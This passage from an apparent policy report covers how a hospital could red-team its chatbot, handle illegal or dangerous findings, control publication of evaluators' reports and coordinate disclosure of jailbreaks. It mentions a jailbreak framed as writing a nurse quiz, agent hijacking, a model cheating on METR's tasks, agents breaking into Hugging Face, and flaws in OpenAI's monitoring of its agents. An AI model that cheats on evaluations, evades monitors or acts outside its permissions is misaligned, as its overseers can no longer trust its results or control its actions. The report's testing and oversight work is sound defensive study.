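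| Counselling for the crowd | Ten of the 200 use three one-hour sessions each | $4,500 |
| Replacement testing | Ten hours, to cover for volunteers who stop early on full pay | $1,000 |
| Software | 20 hours to hide answers until a tester clicks and to end sessions on time | $2,000 |
| Total | | $17,400 |

The crowd's counselling is the least certain cost. In the Korean study, a quarter of the participants had worrying reactions. If the same share of the crowd used three sessions each, their counselling would cost $22,500 and the total would be $35,400. This estimate is probably too high, because the crowd won't be working on the harshest topics, but the hospital could hold the extra $18,000 in reserve. If it can't afford the support, it should have people test fewer sensitive topics.

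Kim and colleagues warn that reactions can appear some time after a session, so the hospital should keep paying for counselling for perhaps six months after the test ends on 20 November. Testers abroad could see a local therapist and claim the cost. The counselling provider should bill the hospital by the number of sessions, without naming the testers. The psychologist should be able to move a volunteer to other work for the same fee without telling the chatbot's managers why.

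## Handling illegal or dangerous findings

A tester normally proves a flaw by submitting the message she typed and the answer she got. Ahmad and colleagues say a report usually also includes a category, a risk rating and notes on how the tester chose the rating. This works well when the flaw is, for example, a wrong dose of paracetamol. But some findings are illegal to keep, some would help an attacker who read the report, and some concern a real person who may need help within the hour.

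The hospital needs separate rules for different kinds of illegal or dangerous findings because the right response differs. Nobody should copy an image of child sexual abuse, even to report it. An expert may have to read instructions for a weapon, but very few other people should. If a message suggests that somebody is about to be attacked, the people who can prevent the attack have to see the message at once.

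### Why good intentions may not protect a tester

Laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) mostly punish making, holding or sharing it, whatever the person's purpose. A tester who gets an image generator to produce CSAM may therefore have committed a crime, even though she was trying to stop offenders from doing the same.

In the United States, sexual images of minors can be illegal even if no real child was involved. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that a federal statute, section 1466A, covers computer-generated images of minors in sexually explicit conduct if they also meet the legal standard for obscenity. Other federal provisions cover pictures altered to show an identifiable child, whether or not they are obscene. Somebody accused of possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images, let nobody but the police see them, and promptly destroyed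 or reported them. This might help a tester who came across one picture by accident, but the defence doesn't cover production, so it wouldn't help a tester who set out to produce one.

Federal law also requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and to preserve what they reported for a year. Individual testers don't have this duty. The hospital's lawyers should decide before the test whether running a chatbot makes the hospital a provider.

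In CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*, published in January 2026, technology policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn writes that US law does not adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users, and asks Congress for a legal safe harbour. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own laws, but this does not protect testers from stricter federal laws. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to create a safe harbour for good-faith work to prevent child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but that would not protect testers from federal law either.

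British law has covered realistic synthetic images of child sexual abuse since 1994. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes a lawyer who sees uncertainty over images that are highly realistic but still recognisably artificial. Because the uncertainty is about which offence applies, it gives a tester little reason to think such images are legal.

AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says that creating or possessing CSAM is illegal in all contexts, so developers can't test for it directly. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says more cautiously that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". A hospital should stay away from the material in either case.

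### The British plan for authorised testers

On 12 November 2025, the British government proposed a legal defence for testers authorised by ministers. According to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, these could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online. The proposal covered child abuse images, extreme pornography, and intimate images made or shared without consent.

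Parliament included the power in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the relevant sections came into force on 29 June. They don't protect anybody yet, because ministers must first create the defence through regulations that both Houses approve, and none seem to have appeared. Ministers would then have to authorise each tester, and could set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. The regulations could also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

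AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. It is helping to design rules that would stop material from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. This approach makes it harder for offenders to pose as researchers, but it excludes almost everyone who tests AI applications for a living. The hospital's crowd is very unlikely to qualify.

The Act makes it an offence to possess written guidance on sexually abusing children. The hospital's chatbot can therefore produce illegal material even though it generates only text, so the hospital can't ignore the problem.

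### Lawful substitutes

The hospital should start by removing abilities that the chatbot doesn't need. If the rented model can generate images, the hospital can switch that feature off, and a tester can check by asking for a picture of a teapot.

The maker of an image generator has no such easy answer, but it can test related abilities separately. Pfefferkorn explains that a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography can combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. Where it is lawful, a developer can check whether the model produces adult sexual content, using prompts that don't mention children. If the model can't produce it, the danger is much smaller. If it can, the developer's safeguards have to prevent the combination, and this test doesn't show whether they do. AISI calls companies' current methods "indirect and imperfect", which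 seems fair.

A newer approach examines a model's capabilities without asking it for anything illegal. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release of 13 July 2026, describes such a method for models that anybody can download and adapt. The method is promising if other researchers can confirm it. But knowing that a model can produce illegal content doesn't show whether an application's filters would block that content, so a sponsor would still have to test the filters another way.

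Moving the work in-house does not solve the problem, because the criminal law applies to employees as well. Ahmad and colleagues suggest internal teams where the law makes outside testing impractical, which makes sense when the concern is trade secrets. It may be better to buy the work from specialists such as Thorn, a child-safety organisation that sells red teaming in this area. The hospital should ask any such supplier which law permits its methods.

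The hospital should prohibit its own testers from asking the chatbot for sexual content involving children, and should award no prizes for doing so. Testers shouldn't assume that such a request is safe because they expect the chatbot to refuse. The chatbot might comply, and in some places even a failed attempt may be a crime.

### Reports that are dangerous to read

Suppose one of the hospital's security testers gets past the supplier's safeguards and the chatbot begins to answer a question about a biological weapon. In most places she can lawfully keep the answer, although in Britain it can be a crime under the Terrorism Act 2000 to hold, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Reporting the flaw is the greater problem, because both the answer and the prompt that produced it could help an attacker, and the prompt may work on every other product that uses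 the same model. If she leaves both out of her report, the hospital has only her word that the flaw exists.

She can avoid this by sending the conversation number. The hospital's log already contains the exchange, so her report needs only the number, the general subject and how many times she tried. The platform needs a separate button that reports dangerous findings without automatically attaching the conversation.

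Somebody still has to judge the answer, because models sometimes write nonsense that sounds confident. The hospital probably employs nobody who can tell the difference, and showing the text to its managers would expose it to more people without helping to assess it. A named security manager should restrict access to the conversation and pass it to the supplier, which is more likely to have suitable experts. The supplier may be able to find the conversation in its own records, but if the hospital has asked it not to store messages, the hospital will have to send an encrypted copy.

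Experts can also report a judgement instead of the text. OpenAI says it asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of its models that answers any request. They scored how much the answers would help a novice, and noted whether the model gave detailed steps or only less useful summaries. The company can use the scores to judge how worried it should be, and experts learn less from a dangerous answer than a novice would. But outsiders can't check the scores, and an expert may misjudge what a novice would find helpful. Vetting the experts reduces the risk that one will misuse an answer, but it can't rule out misuse years later.

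A sponsor can use testers it hasn't vetted if they test with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject. For example, the supplier could invent a medicine, give the model a description of it and add the description to the subjects its safeguards must block. A tester who gets the chatbot to reveal the description has beaten the safeguards but obtained only fiction. The message that worked is still sensitive, because it may also work on real subjects. Suppose testers find 100 ways to get the description, and the supplier's staff privately find that 30 of them also defeat the safeguards on a real subject. Counting the stand-in results alone would overstate the weakness and miss any attack that works only on the real subject.

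Some findings should be reported to a government. OpenAI works with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies may be better placed than a hospital to warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. But they are not emergency services, and they may not accept a report from a hospital they have never dealt with. The hospital should ask them before the test whether they would accept one, and plan to report to them if the supplier doesn't respond.

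### When several testers find the same thing

A crowd multiplies the number of people who know about a dangerous flaw. If each of 200 testers independently has a 3% chance of finding it, six will find it on average, and the chance that at least two do is 98%. If each of those six has a 90% chance of reporting it at once and keeping no copy, the chance that all six do so is only 53% (0.9⁶).

Testers may also increase the danger by talking to each other. If one knows how to start an attack and another knows how to finish it, they could put together a complete attack by exchanging tips. The hospital could give each tester a private channel to its security manager and no general chat room. But testers can set up their own chat groups, and someone who never hears from the others may assume that one of them has already reported the flaw. The hospital has also promised to let testers discuss the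 work with their team for the sake of their wellbeing. It should add that this doesn't include sharing the wording of a dangerous attack.

**Immediate-stop rules** require a tester to end the conversation as soon as she gets a dangerous answer. This limits how much hazardous text the testing produces, but it leaves the hospital unsure how often the attack works. One specialist can measure this later, with the supplier's permission. A layperson may not recognise a dangerous answer, so the rule should also cover answers that only seem dangerous.

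Stopping the whole crowd discreetly is harder. If the hospital suddenly closes one subject, it tells 200 people where to look. It could instead close the chatbot for an hour every evening and make urgent changes then, so the break wouldn't seem suspicious. In a serious case it should still close the chatbot at once, even though this gives the testers a hint.

**Rewards for early reporting** discourage testers from saving a flaw for later, but if six people find the same flaw, paying only the first gives the other five a reason to take it elsewhere. They might submit the attack to the supplier, a bank and several other companies, each of which would then hold a copy. Paying $500 to everyone who reports within two hours of finding the flaw would cost the hospital $3,000 for six people. If one of them told four friends, there would be ten claims, and his group would collect $2,500 instead of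 $500. Splitting a fixed $3,000 among all ten would cap the cost, but his group would still get $1,500. The log can help the hospital spot shared attacks, since an honest finder has usually failed several times first, while a friend's conversation may begin with the finished attack.

Secure submission by conversation number keeps attacks out of email and off the crowd platform, but testers may still remember them or have screenshots. Testers often keep screenshots to prove that they were first, so the hospital should give them less reason to do so by sending an automatic receipt showing the time and the conversation number.

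### Real patients and real threats

The test copy contains only invented patients, so a real record would mean a serious error, perhaps that somebody copied live data into the system. A record that looks real may also be a false alarm, because a model can make up a plausible name and address. The tester shouldn't search for the person online to check. She should stop and telephone, and let the hospital compare the details with its own records.

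If the record is real, the hospital may have to report a data breach. Under EU and UK data protection law, it has 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. US health privacy rules require it to tell affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The hospital needs to know whose data appeared and which testers saw it, so it can't simply wipe the conversation.

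Real threats are harder to recognise because testers write so many false ones. Someone checking how the chatbot handles violence might pose as an angry patient and write that he is going to hurt a nurse. The hospital could ask testers to choose a scenario beforehand, and examine any threat that falls outside it or names a real person. This would catch a tester who drops the role, but it might miss one who uses the role to make a threat he means. If there is doubt, a clinician should phone the tester and ask. The clinician should call the police immediately if the danger seems real or the tester can't be reached, but not about every invented threat, because that would frighten innocent testers and waste officers' time.

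### The escalation procedure

The hospital could print these instructions on one page and show them before every session:

> If the chatbot shows you anything that may be illegal, may help someone cause serious harm, or seems to concern a real person, stop. Do not copy, photograph, forward or delete it. Call the test line and give the conversation number. If you think someone is in immediate danger, call emergency services first. You will not lose pay for stopping.

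The security manager answers the line or arranges for a trained deputy to answer it. Whoever answers can lock a conversation, which removes everyone's access to it without copying or deleting anything.

| Finding | Within an hour | Within a day | Within a week | Preserve | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM | Security manager locks the conversation and calls the lawyer | Lawyer contacts the police or the official reporting service; supplier hears of the problem but gets no copy | Medical director decides whether the launch can go ahead | Conversation number, time, account, version and a log of decisions; the material only as the law or the police require | The material and any stray copies, once the police and the lawyer agree |
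| Dangerous technical information | Security manager locks the conversation and alerts the supplier | Supplier's experts assess it; a government institute hears if the supplier hasn't replied | Supplier reports on a fix; medical director decides on the launch | One encrypted copy, with two named readers | Testers' notes and screenshots at once; the encrypted copy after a successful retest |
| Real patient's data | Security manager disconnects the source and tells the data protection officer | Officer and lawyer decide whether it is a reportable breach | Regulator hears within 72 hours where that rule applies; affected patients hear as the law requires | Whose data appeared, who saw it and how it got there | Copies held by testers and the platform, once the hospital has recorded them |
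| Threat to a person | Clinician assesses it and calls the police if it seems real | Police advise on warning the person threatened | Medical director reviews the response | Exact words, time and account details | Spare copies, once the police have theirs |

The hardest decisions are about what to keep. If the hospital counts as a provider under US law and reports an illegal image, it has to preserve the image for a year. But the tester who saw it may lose her defence to a possession charge if she keeps a copy, and the hospital needs to know about any copy on her computer before she destroys it. One compromise is to tell testers not to delete anything for the hour it takes to reach a lawyer. The lawyer should approve this rule before the test, and may want a different one for each country.

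The hospital's contract with its testing firm creates a similar conflict, because it requires the firm to keep a record of every run for two years. If an automated run produces an illegal image, following the contract could break criminal law. The contract should say that the firm keeps the entry for the run but holds the image only as the law or the police require. The entry can include a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. The fingerprint could later show that a file held by the police came from that run, though it couldn't show what was in a file that nobody had kept.

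A deletion date can also conflict with a lawsuit. If a patient sues over a leaked record, a court may expect the hospital to keep evidence that privacy law would otherwise require it to erase. The lawyer should then suspend the deletion in writing, limit access to the people handling the case and set a date to review the decision.

Confidentiality shouldn't delay any of these calls. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a duty, not yet in force, for adults doing certain work with children in England to report suspected child sex offences, including those they suspect from an image. A report under this duty would not breach any obligation of confidence. A paediatrician may not be doing that kind of work while she tests a chatbot, but the hospital's agreement already lets her report a suspected crime to the police.

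## Deciding what is published and who else is told

After any urgent calls, the hospital has to decide what to tell patients, other hospitals and other companies about the test. The specialists may want to publish their results in full, while the chatbot's managers may prefer a short statement that the test went well. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar disagreement with the organisations that evaluate their models.

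### The sponsor's case

A sponsor that controls publication can safely show testers more. It won't hand over source code that it expects to appear in a public report. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA, with access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and very reasonable for them to check reports for secrets.

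The risk to secrets is greater with embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Two people familiar with the companies' talks told Reuters that AI companies feared such evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One of them said the companies might have employees watch the evaluators at work and bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Neither measure limits what evaluators publish, but a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a company's training data might explain both why its model is so good at chemistry and why the model is dangerous.

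Sponsors also need time to fix flaws and a chance to correct misleading figures. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if attempts with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI would have been right to object if an evaluator had published only the highest one.

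### The tester's case

A sponsor may also object for bad reasons. Reuters points out that the AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings, and a frightening report might put investors off. The hospital has less at stake, but its managers still want to launch on 1 December.

A confidentiality agreement can stop testers from taking a warning beyond the organization that ignored it. In June 2024, 13 current and former AI workers complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to act, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. A tester who reports a wrong dose from the chatbot has the same problem if the hospital does nothing. Her agreement lets her tell a regulator, but patients may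 keep trusting the chatbot while the regulator investigates.

Publication also makes good results more believable. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Since OpenAI decides what is relevant, a system card with no bad findings is weak evidence that the assessors had none.

Even full control over the text wouldn't make a tester independent. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies provide access and free use of their models. METR lists its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, which is possible because anybody can download those models, unlike an unreleased version of Claude. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged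 access "comes at a cost".

### Comment, redaction, approval and veto

"Editorial control" can mean any of four powers. A right to comment lets the hospital read a draft and suggest changes, which the tester may ignore. A right of redaction lets it remove certain information, such as a patient's name, from a report that the tester otherwise controls. With a right of approval, the tester can't publish until the hospital agrees, so the hospital can block a report by not replying. With a veto, the tester may publish unless the hospital objects, so someone has to take responsibility for stopping the report.

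The sponsor can protect its legitimate interests without the power to approve or veto publication. It can comment on a draft to correct errors, redact secrets, and use a fixed delay to repair a flaw before the report comes out. Redaction is the hardest of these to limit. If the sponsor can remove all the evidence for a conclusion, readers can't check it and have to trust the tester.

A developer's comments can also have a lot of influence on a report. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported on how agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and got more complete transcripts only on their last visit, after they pointed out gaps. Reuters reports that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by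 their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls.

A developer can have more power over a report than it uses. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as robust oversight.

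METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had better terms, because none of the participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. However, each company could redact its own non-public information, and until it approved the use of that information, it could leave without any announcement. Leaving this way works like a veto over the company's own results, and readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.

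METR also admits that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided striking comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Omitting such claims is often good editing, but METR says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced such decisions, and a contract clause can't remove that pressure.

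### Promises and negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". In a public letter, evaluators set out their minimum conditions, which were independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and AI executives signed at the end of the month, included independent evaluation but no rules for carrying it out.

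On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The sources were anonymous and the terms were changing, so the report is better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what they signed.

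Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. New firms probably make more mistakes, but commenting would be enough to correct them. A right to approve their reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

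OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Nine days later, METR and Redwood described an earlier project at OpenAI that had stricter terms.

### The pilot inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to CNA, OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

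OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected greater transparency in future.

UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports, citing CNBC, that the project wasn't meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. This limit is reasonable because a detailed account could help somebody evade the system. Keeping the redactions themselves secret is harder to justify, since disclosing that OpenAI had removed something important would seldom reveal what it was. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

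### Four agreements in November

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November for a first phase of embedded assessments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and will also assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it learns.

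Apollo's terms are the most detailed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement that a team of six will publish two reports over a four-month project. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

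Information from conversations with OpenAI staff has an extra restriction. Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which protects OpenAI if an employee says something mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

| Arrangement | What the developer could keep out of the public report | What the evaluator could tell readers about it |
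|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Anything that depended on non-public information | METR disclosed OpenAI's power and reported no change to its conclusions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Its own non-public information, or all of it by leaving early | METR noted only redactions it considered highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details in the summary | No independent disclosure of redactions |
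| Apollo's project at OpenAI | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't otherwise establish | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

Apollo's terms are a clear improvement on the pilot's, but OpenAI still decides much of what Apollo can examine. Even with full freedom to publish, an evaluator can't warn anyone about a model it never saw. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though not merely because it is unfavourable.

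Critics compared the agreements with a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz fairly concludes that the agreements are welcome but fall short of Altman's promise.

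### What staff may tell an evaluator

Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can ask for more people to be approved, but an employee with something awkward to tell them may not want the company to know.

The rule came soon after a dispute over such conversations. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports an allegation that the mishandling included sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

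Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details of what he had said or when. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that all three denied being the source of a press article about security concerns.

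ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a fuller account that OpenAI gave on 9 October. The company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their published letter. It insisted that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and declined to argue over the details in public.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the breach was, and the researchers can't prove the company's motive, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, employees who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator now have a reason to say less. The hospital could give its staff a written list of subjects they may discuss with testers, and promise not to punish anyone for answering honestly about them.

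### How a veto weakens a clean result

Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of a serious flaw before testing. A test catches the flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such chatbots, 300 have the flaw, and tests catch it in 240. If testers publish every adverse finding, the other 760 chatbots have no adverse report. Only 60 of those have the flaw, so a chatbot with no adverse report has about an 8% chance of having it, down from 30%.

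If every sponsor has a veto and sponsors release only a quarter of adverse findings, readers see 60 adverse reports and sponsors suppress the other 180. That leaves 940 chatbots without an adverse report, and 240 of them have the flaw. If readers can't tell suppression from a clean result, the chance that a chatbot without an adverse report has the flaw falls only to about 26%.

More generally, if *r* is the share of adverse findings that sponsors release, the chance of a flaw when no adverse report appears is

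0.3(1 − 0.8*r*) / [0.3(1 − 0.8*r*) + 0.7].

With *r* = 1 this gives 8%, and with *r* = 0 it gives 30%, the same as if nobody had tested anything.

The veto hurts the 700 sponsors whose chatbots don't have the flaw. They paid for a test that found nothing, but readers still see a 26% chance that their chatbots are dangerous. A sponsor that would never suppress a finding has the same problem if it keeps a veto, because readers can't know its intentions. So a sponsor that expects a good result has a selfish reason to give up the veto.

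These percentages are invented, and METR's experience suggests that a company with a right of approval may not use it to change conclusions. A suppressed finding can also protect patients if the sponsor acts on it. If the sponsors privately repaired 150 of the 180 suppressed flaws before launch, only 90 of the 940 chatbots, about 10%, would still have the flaw. Readers could not know about the repairs, so a patient choosing between two chatbots would have no reason to prefer the repaired one.

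### Disclosed redactions and advance registration

**Disclosed redactions** let a sponsor keep material secret while acknowledging that it has done so. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face incident, opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR went further and listed the redactions, which covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Readers could get some idea of how much the redactions mattered without seeing the text.

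If the tester in the example must add a notice whenever the sponsor removes something important to her conclusions, the 180 suppressed findings carry notices. That leaves 760 chatbots with neither an adverse report nor a notice, and each again has an 8% chance of having the flaw. If testers failed to flag half of the suppressed findings, perhaps to stay on good terms with sponsors, that chance would be 18%.

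Sponsors also redact harmless secrets, so a notice doesn't prove that a chatbot is dangerous. Suppose a tenth of the 760 reports with no adverse finding also carry a notice, including a tenth of those where the test missed the flaw. Then 186 of the 256 notices, or 73%, would concern a flawed chatbot. A sponsor with a harmless secret would have a good reason to let an independent person read the redacted passage and confirm that it was harmless.

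**Advance registration** means recording a test before it starts. The hospital would record the chatbot's version, the testers, the questions, the scoring rules and the report's due date. If no report appears, outsiders can ask what happened to it.

Registration also stops a sponsor from commissioning several tests and publishing only the best. If a chatbot has the flaw and three testers each have an independent 80% chance of catching it, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one misses it. A sponsor that publishes only a clean report could therefore pass off almost half of the flawed chatbots as safe, compared with a fifth after a single test. Readers of that report would think the chance of a flaw was 8%, when it was actually 17%.

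Fixing the scoring rules in advance makes it harder to choose a convenient number afterwards. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it already had a standard rule that cheating counted as failure, and it reported the alternative figures as well. Without such a rule, an evaluator who wanted to please the developer could have picked whichever of the three figures the developer preferred, without fabricating anything.

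If the hospital doesn't want rivals to read about an unreleased product, it could leave a dated copy of the plan with a university or another hospital, which would publish it at launch, or on a fixed date if the product never launched. Testers should still report problems that the plan didn't anticipate, as long as they label them as unplanned.

For its own report, the hospital could rely on commenting on the draft, making limited redactions and delaying publication for a fixed period. The agreement already gives it 14 days to review a draft. The agreement could also give the tester a right to disclose every important redaction. The pharmacist who hears the crowd's appeals could settle medical disputes about what is important, but a security expert from outside the hospital would need to settle technical ones.

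### When the flaw is in other products too

If the hospital publishes the findings in its own name, they may not reach everyone who needs a warning. The security specialist's jailbreak, in which she claims to be writing a quiz for student nurses, may exploit a weakness in the rented model rather than in the hospital's instructions. If so, it could also work on other products built on that model, and perhaps on models from other developers, who often use similar training material and safeguards.

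In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes later on an agreed schedule. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI worked with CAISI in July 2025 and published its account on 12 September.

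CAISI first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Another developer might have had different software flaws but the same weakness to hijacking. A report sent only to the company whose software had the flaws could therefore leave other companies unaware of the hijacking weakness.

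Before 2025, researchers often had no good way to give such warnings. A March 2024 letter from more than 200 researchers asked for direct channels to report flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that the only reports with any effect were "gotcha" moments that embarrassed a company, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. Publicizing a flaw this way may get it fixed, but attackers can also learn about it.

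*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) addresses flaws that carry over from one company's AI system to another's. It proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security flaws, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it may concern. With a standard form, a tester wouldn't have to rewrite the same finding for ten companies. A shared coordinator could contact companies the tester didn't know were using the model. But the coordinator would hold a valuable collection of working attacks, so it would need strong security. It would also need enough staff to reject bad reports.

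### How an NDA blocks the warning

If the hospital copied OpenAI's Supplier wording, its tester isn't allowed to tell another developer about the jailbreak. The exception covers only regulators, the police and lawyers. The hospital might not be free to warn anybody either, if its contract with the model's supplier treats weaknesses in the model as confidential. The supplier can warn its customers, but it might prefer to repair the model quietly and avoid questions about how long the flaw had existed.

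A bank that rents the same model therefore hears only if the tester tells the hospital, the hospital tells the supplier, and the supplier tells the bank. If each step independently has an 80% chance, the bank has only a 51% chance of hearing (0.8³). Suppose the tester may also tell a coordinator, who warns the bank directly, and both of these steps have the same 80% chance. This second route works 64% of the time, and the chance that at least one route works rises to 82%.

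Warning more companies also raises the chance of a leak. If 20 companies receive the working attack and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. Most of these companies don't need the attack itself. A bank could switch off a risky feature after a general warning, while the supplier needs the exact messages to repair the model. Hazardous details need the tighter handling the hospital has already set up.

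The hospital should agree with its supplier before the test on who else will be told about a flaw. Their contract could let the hospital and its testers warn other affected companies five working days after telling the supplier, or at once if criminals are already using the flaw. The warning would leave out patients' data, the hospital's code and the supplier's trade secrets. The supplier would promise to warn its other customers and to name a security contact.

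For the jailbreak that the tester confirmed on 8 December, the schedule could look like this:

| Date | Who hears | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2026 | The hospital and the supplier | The conversation, the version and how often the attack worked |
| By 15 December | The supplier's other customers, and developers whose models may have the same weakness | A general warning, a temporary precaution and a security contact |
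| After the warning, on request | Security staff at developers that need to test their own models | The working attack, by an encrypted channel |
| When the supplier has a fix | The supplier's other customers | What to update and how to check that it worked |
| By 8 March 2027 | The public | What went wrong, when the hospital and supplier first heard, and what remains unfixed |

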